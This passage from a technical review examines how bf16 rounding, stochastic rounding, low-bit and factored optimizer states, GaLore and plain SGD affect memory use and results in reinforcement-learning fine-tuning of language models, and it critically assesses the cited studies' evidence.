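*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) treats the same fact as a defect. Gao and Gao found that only 0.4–0.5% of the weights in a 1.7-billion-parameter model changed per step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They estimate that the sampling policy reflects the master weights from 50 to 150 steps earlier.

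The term "lag" best describes the start of a run. Fine-tuning usually begins with a published BF16 model, so every master weight starts exactly on a BF16 value, and at first every rounded weight stays there while its master weight moves. When the master weight passes the midpoint between two BF16 values, the rounded weight jumps a full spacing and is briefly ahead. For a weight near 0.02 that moves by 0.000001 per step, the first jump comes after 61 steps and later jumps come every 122 steps. Most of the runs by Gao and Gao lasted 150 steps, so this initial phase took up much of the training. It would matter less in a run of several thousand steps at a constant learning rate.

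The usual checks for a training-inference mismatch can't detect the problem, because the sampling engine and the trainer compute with the same rounded weights. On mathematics problems and logic puzzles, Gao and Gao measured an average difference of about 0.01 in log-probability per token between the two engines. The difference between the rounded weights and the FP32 master weights grew to 0.10–0.45. Lowering the learning rate, a proposed remedy for the ordinary mismatch, makes this second difference larger because fewer updates move a weight past a rounding midpoint.

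### Evidence that the lost updates slow learning

Nazemi and colleagues first removed the ordinary mismatch by making both engines produce the same bits. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16 and in FP16, whose values are eight times closer together. For a weight of median size, an update must exceed 0.000061 to change the BF16 value but only 0.0000076 to change the FP16 value.

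After the four updates from the first batch of responses, 1.16% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.21% of the FP16 weights. FP16 also reached any given reward in fewer iterations. To separate precision from the formats' other differences, Nazemi and colleagues simulated versions of BF16 with one, two or three extra bits of precision and the same range. Each extra bit made training faster, and with three, which matches FP16's precision, training closely tracked the FP16 run. This is good evidence that lost updates cause at least part of BF16's slower training.

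Stochastic rounding of the BF16 copy closed the gap. Its reward curves matched those of FP16 for models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters, without FP16's risk of numbers too large or too small for the format. Doubling the learning rate also closed the gap, but at rewards above 0.7 the model had drifted about 1.5 times as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, while stochastic rounding added little drift. Raising the learning rate is therefore an option when only reward per step matters, but keeping the model close to its starting point is a reason to change the rounding instead.

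These are mainly results about speed. On the AIME competitions, ordinary BF16 trailed at first and usually caught up later in training.

### Does better rounding also improve the final model?

Gao and Gao report larger benefits. Their method, Fair Cast, uses stochastic rounding or carries the rounding error forward, and the trainer computes its gradient with exactly the weights that produced the responses. The table shows a selection of test scores for the weights used in sampling:

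| Task and model size | Runs (ordinary / Fair Cast) | Ordinary rounding | Fair Cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra logic puzzles, 1.7 billion | 3 / 4 | 33 ± 10 | 57 ± 16 |
| GSM8K, 0.6 billion | 3 / 3 | 71.3 ± 2.5 | 76.4 ± 2.4 |
| MATH (levels 3–5), 0.6 billion | 3 / 3 | 50.6 ± 2.5 | 53.3 ± 1.5 |
| MATH (levels 3–5), 1.7 billion | 1 / 1 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| MBPP+ programming, 1.7 billion | 4 / 4 | 59.5 ± 0.7 | 61.8 ± 1.7 |
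| Finding rules for lists, 1.7 billion | 1 / 1 | 66.8 | 52.3 |

Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 of 25 pairs of runs and more than one point behind in one. That pattern is stronger evidence than any single row. The gain on GSM8K, for example, is about 2.5 standard errors, slightly below the threshold for statistical significance with three seeds per method.

The average gain of 6.1 points overstates what a user should expect, because it depends heavily on the zebra puzzles, where every run with ordinary rounding collapsed. Without those puzzles, the average gain is about 2.5 points. The 6.1-point average also seems to leave out a fourth Fair Cast run on the zebra puzzles, which fell to 34% near the end. The published scores give a gain of about 6 points only if that run is excluded.

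The list task shows that delayed updates can help. Without the delay, the model soon learned to write only the final answer, and accuracy stalled. When Gao and Gao sampled from a moving average of the master weights, which restores a delay of about 20 steps, the model kept writing out its reasoning and scored about 71%, higher than with ordinary rounding.

Both groups found that changing the rounding only in the sampling engine is harmful or insufficient. In Gao and Gao's tests, one version of this change made accuracy collapse to zero in all four long runs. In Nazemi and colleagues' tests, the reward stopped rising well below the FP16 level. This is probably because the trainer then computes with weights rounded differently from those in the sampling engine, which creates the usual mismatch that both groups had avoided.

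Gradient checkpointing can reintroduce a small version of this problem. The main Fair Cast runs substituted the stochastically rounded weights only during the forward pass, so when checkpointing reran a layer, it used the master weights with ordinary rounding and computed a different function from the first pass. A second version of the code kept the substituted weights in place until the backward pass finished. This version gave similar scores on a small model (97.7% against 96.7% on one task, 75.6% against 74.2% on another), so the error probably had little effect here.

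An earlier study seems to contradict these results. *RL's Razor* (Singh, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributed the small number of changed weights in reinforcement learning to BF16 and reported identical performance with FP32, but gave no numbers. Miahi and Belilovsky add that no weights stayed unchanged in that study when training used FP32. Rounding may therefore have determined which weights changed without affecting performance. The findings could be compatible if both formats reach the same score but BF16 takes longer, as it usually did on AIME. Without the size of the effect or the number of runs, the report of identical performance doesn't rule out the two- or three-point gains in several of the rows above.

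### The usual reference run is an approximation too

Let $q(\theta)$ be the rounded weights and $U$ Adam's rule for turning a gradient into an update. A run entirely in FP32, ignoring its much smaller rounding errors, and the usual mixed-precision run make these updates:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-U\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-U\big(\nabla\ell(q(\theta_t))\big)$$

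The usual run computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. In GRPO, it also samples the responses from $q(\theta_t)$. An exact memory saving only has to reproduce the usual run's update, including the error from this mismatch, so a method that departs from that run isn't necessarily worse. For example, stochastic rounding changes the results but may bring them closer to those of an FP32 run.

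Training in FP32 throughout also takes 16 bytes per parameter, because it needs no separate BF16 copy. But activations and the sampling engine's weights take twice as much memory as in BF16, and the arithmetic is slower.

Saving the FP32 master weights at the end of a run is risky because training never sampled responses from them. In one run on programming problems, Gao and Gao found that the BF16 weights solved 59.8% of a test set at step 99, while the FP32 weights they came from solved 9.1%. In another test on the same benchmark, converting the saved FP32 weights to BF16 gave 58.5%, but converting them to FP16, which is more precise than BF16, gave 16.5%. The gap varied a lot across nine runs with ordinary rounding. Five had a gap of at least 12 points at some stage, and two still had one at the end. The safest choice is to test and release the BF16 weights that produced the training responses.

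### Storing Adam's averages in fewer bits

The two averages take up 56 GB, twice as much as the master weights. The simplest saving is to store them in BF16, which PyTorch's AdamW does automatically when the trained weights are in BF16. However, rounding can then prevent $v$ from ever falling. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, an update with a zero gradient should reduce $v$ by 0.1%, but neighboring BF16 numbers are at least 0.39% apart, so the result rounds back to the old value. $v$ can still rise when a squared gradient is several times larger than the average, so one burst of large gradients would permanently shorten a weight's later steps.

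With $\beta_2=0.95$, $v$ falls by up to 5% per update, which BF16 can represent. Singh used this setting and found in a simulation that storing the averages in BF16 changed the mean step by less than 0.2%. That result doesn't carry over to TRL's default of 0.999, where $v$ falls by at most 0.1% per update, a change too small for BF16 to represent. Raising $\beta_2$ further to suit small batches makes the problem worse.

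8-bit optimizers divide each average into blocks and store one FP32 scale per block and one byte per entry. The two averages then take a little over 14 GB instead of 56 GB. If the 256 codes for $v$ were evenly spaced from zero to the largest value in a block, any entry below 1/510 of the largest would round to zero. Because $v$ contains squares, this would happen to any weight whose typical gradient is at least 23 times smaller than the largest one in the block. Adam would then divide $m$ by $\delta$ alone, so if $m$ is $10^{-7}$ and $\delta$ is $10^{-8}$, the step would be ten times the learning rate.

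For this reason, 8-bit optimizers place more of their codes near zero. This keeps small entries from rounding to zero but makes every entry less precise. Codes covering a range of a million to one would be about 6% apart. Each block's scale is stored in FP32, so the block as a whole can rise or fall slowly, but a slow change in one entry relative to the rest of its block can be lost to rounding.

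### Factored averages and projected gradients

Adafactor saves more by not storing $v$ entry by entry. For a weight matrix, it keeps only the sum of each row, $R_i$, and of each column, $C_j$, and estimates

$$\hat v_{ij}=\frac{R_i\,C_j}{\sum_k R_k}$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The estimate is exact when every row is a multiple of the same pattern, as in this first example, but not in the second:

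$$\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}9&1\\1&9\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\5&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Adam divides by the square root of $v$. In the second example, Adam would divide by 3 or 1, depending on the entry, but Adafactor divides by 2.2 everywhere. Weights with large gradients therefore take steps a third longer than they would under Adam, and those with small gradients take steps less than half as long. In its usual form, Adafactor also drops $m$, so it saves almost all of the 56 GB.

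GaLore keeps ordinary Adam averages but of a smaller gradient. For a gradient matrix $G$, it finds the $r$ directions in which $G$ is largest and collects them as the columns of a matrix $P$. The update is then

$$\tilde G=P^{\top}G,\qquad \Delta W=-\eta\,P\,\mathrm{Adam}(\tilde G)$$

where Adam stands for the ratio of the corrected averages. At rank 128, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs about 5% of the usual space for the averages and $P$ together. Suppose the gradient has strength 3 in one direction and 1 in another, and $r=1$. GaLore follows only the first direction. The software recalculates $P$ at intervals, so the second direction gets its turn if it later becomes the stronger one, but not if the gradient stays the same.

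GaLore can combine many directions over a training run, so it can make any change to the weights, whereas LoRA limits the total change to a low-rank product. However, GaLore must first compute the full gradient, which takes 14 GB to store unless the software updates one layer at a time. Updating layer by layer rules out ordinary gradient accumulation.

Ranganath's survey covers these optimizers for pretraining and full fine-tuning, and defines training as predicting the next token of a fixed set of texts. Good results in that setting don't establish how the optimizers behave in GRPO, where gradients are noisier and the model produces its own data. GaLore's performance in GRPO depends on whether directions chosen from one batch still suit the following ones, while the methods that simplify $v$ depend on how much reinforcement learning needs $v$ at all. The most informative experiment removes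 the averages altogether.

### Plain gradient descent instead of Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the rule $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta g$ and stores no averages. It usually trains large language models badly. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, tested it in reinforcement learning on models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used GRPO with a batch of 256. The mathematics runs used 35,000 problems, four responses per problem and a limit of 3,072 tokens, and lasted 270 steps. The table gives the mean score on five mathematics tests and one science test, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer:

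| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with $m$ | RMSProp ($v$ only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

With a limit of 3,000 tokens, SGD scored 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than AdamW for all three models. On programming problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 8.7 points higher after training with SGD when given a single attempt, and 1.6 points higher when given ten. For that model, SGD reduced peak memory by 15.7 GB, slightly more than the 13.6 GB that AdamW's two averages take up.

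Mukherjee and colleagues also tried PPO, with similar results. They also did a longer run of 500 steps on puzzles that become harder as the model improves, where SGD scored slightly lower. The published gap is 0.6 points with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, but the six listed scores give a gap of 1.2. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the gap is 1.5.

These results make it plausible that SGD is good enough for GRPO, but not that it is better than AdamW. The two AIME exams make up a third of each mean, and their scores look like one attempt at each of 30 problems, so a single answer changes an exam's score by 3.3 points. The results tables don't show variation between seeds or the scores before training, so it is hard to tell how much either optimizer improved the models. The tuning was also uneven, because the researchers tried five learning rates between 0.001 and 10 for SGD on the 8-billion-parameter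 model but always used $10^{-6}$ for AdamW. An independent replication that tunes both optimizers equally would be more informative than further benchmarks with the same settings.

### Why SGD might work here

Mukherjee and colleagues offer two measurements as reasons. In the first, the standard deviation of $\sqrt v$ across weights was 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. If all the values were nearly equal, dividing by them would amount to using a single learning rate. But Adam depends on the ratios between values, and if every gradient were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor while the ratios stayed the same. In their plot of $\eta/\sqrt v$ during GRPO, values range from 0.1 to 100, with most weights between 1 and 10, so they are far from equal.

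The second measurement compares $m$ with the next gradient. In supervised training, the two pointed in almost the same direction (cosine 0.997), while in reinforcement learning they were nearly perpendicular (−0.007). The researchers suggest that old gradients are misleading because the policy keeps changing. Noise is another explanation, since two noisy gradients can be nearly perpendicular even if they share a small useful component. In that case, averaging would help. Each measurement also comes from only one training step.

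The benchmark results are more convincing than these explanations. RMSProp, which keeps $v$ and drops $m$, outperformed AdamW for all three models in the table, so dropping $m$ alone may be a safe way to save 28 GB. RMSProp's step sizes also stay close to Adam's, which makes it easier to tune than SGD.

### What "fewer than 0.02% of parameters" means

*Do We Need Adam?* reports that SGD changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights in the best case, compared with about 10% for AdamW. Elsewhere, Mukherjee and colleagues give a range of 0.02% to 0.46%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share was 0.06% on mathematics and 0.16% in the longer run.

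These figures count only changes larger than 0.00001 in models trained in BF16. Below about 0.002, neighboring BF16 numbers are less than 0.00001 apart, so a small weight can move to the next value without being counted. A larger weight is counted only once it rounds to a different BF16 value. In FP32, almost every weight with a nonzero gradient would change.

The learning rate explains why SGD changes so few weights. If $\eta/\sqrt v$ is between 1 and 10 for most weights at Adam's rate of $10^{-6}$, their typical gradients lie between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. SGD multiplies these gradients by 0.1, so it moves the weights by at most about $10^{-7}$ per step, a tenth of Adam's largest typical step. A weight near 0.02 would need about 610 such steps in one direction to change its BF16 value, and the mathematics runs had only 270 steps. Only the few weights with much larger gradients moved far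 enough to change. SGD still achieved comparable scores, which suggests that many of Adam's changes aren't needed for these tests.

SGD therefore depends on the FP32 master weights even more than Adam does. Without them, a weight near 0.02 would change only if its gradient in a single step exceeded 0.0006. Dropping both the averages and the master weights would reduce storage to 4 bytes per parameter, but most of the updates could be lost to rounding.

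SGD also lacks Adam's protection against a gradient that is wrong by a constant factor. If the code doesn't divide by the number of micro-batches and there are eight, each step becomes eight times as long, unless gradient clipping limits it. Changing GRPO's denominator from the number of tokens to a large constant is a legitimate choice, but it also rescales the gradient, making it smaller, so the learning rate has to rise to match. In the five-rate test on the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.1 and 1 worked about equally well, 0.01 learned too slowly, and 10 made training collapse. The smaller model needed 0.01 with PPO, so a rate that works for one algorithm isn't a safe default for another.
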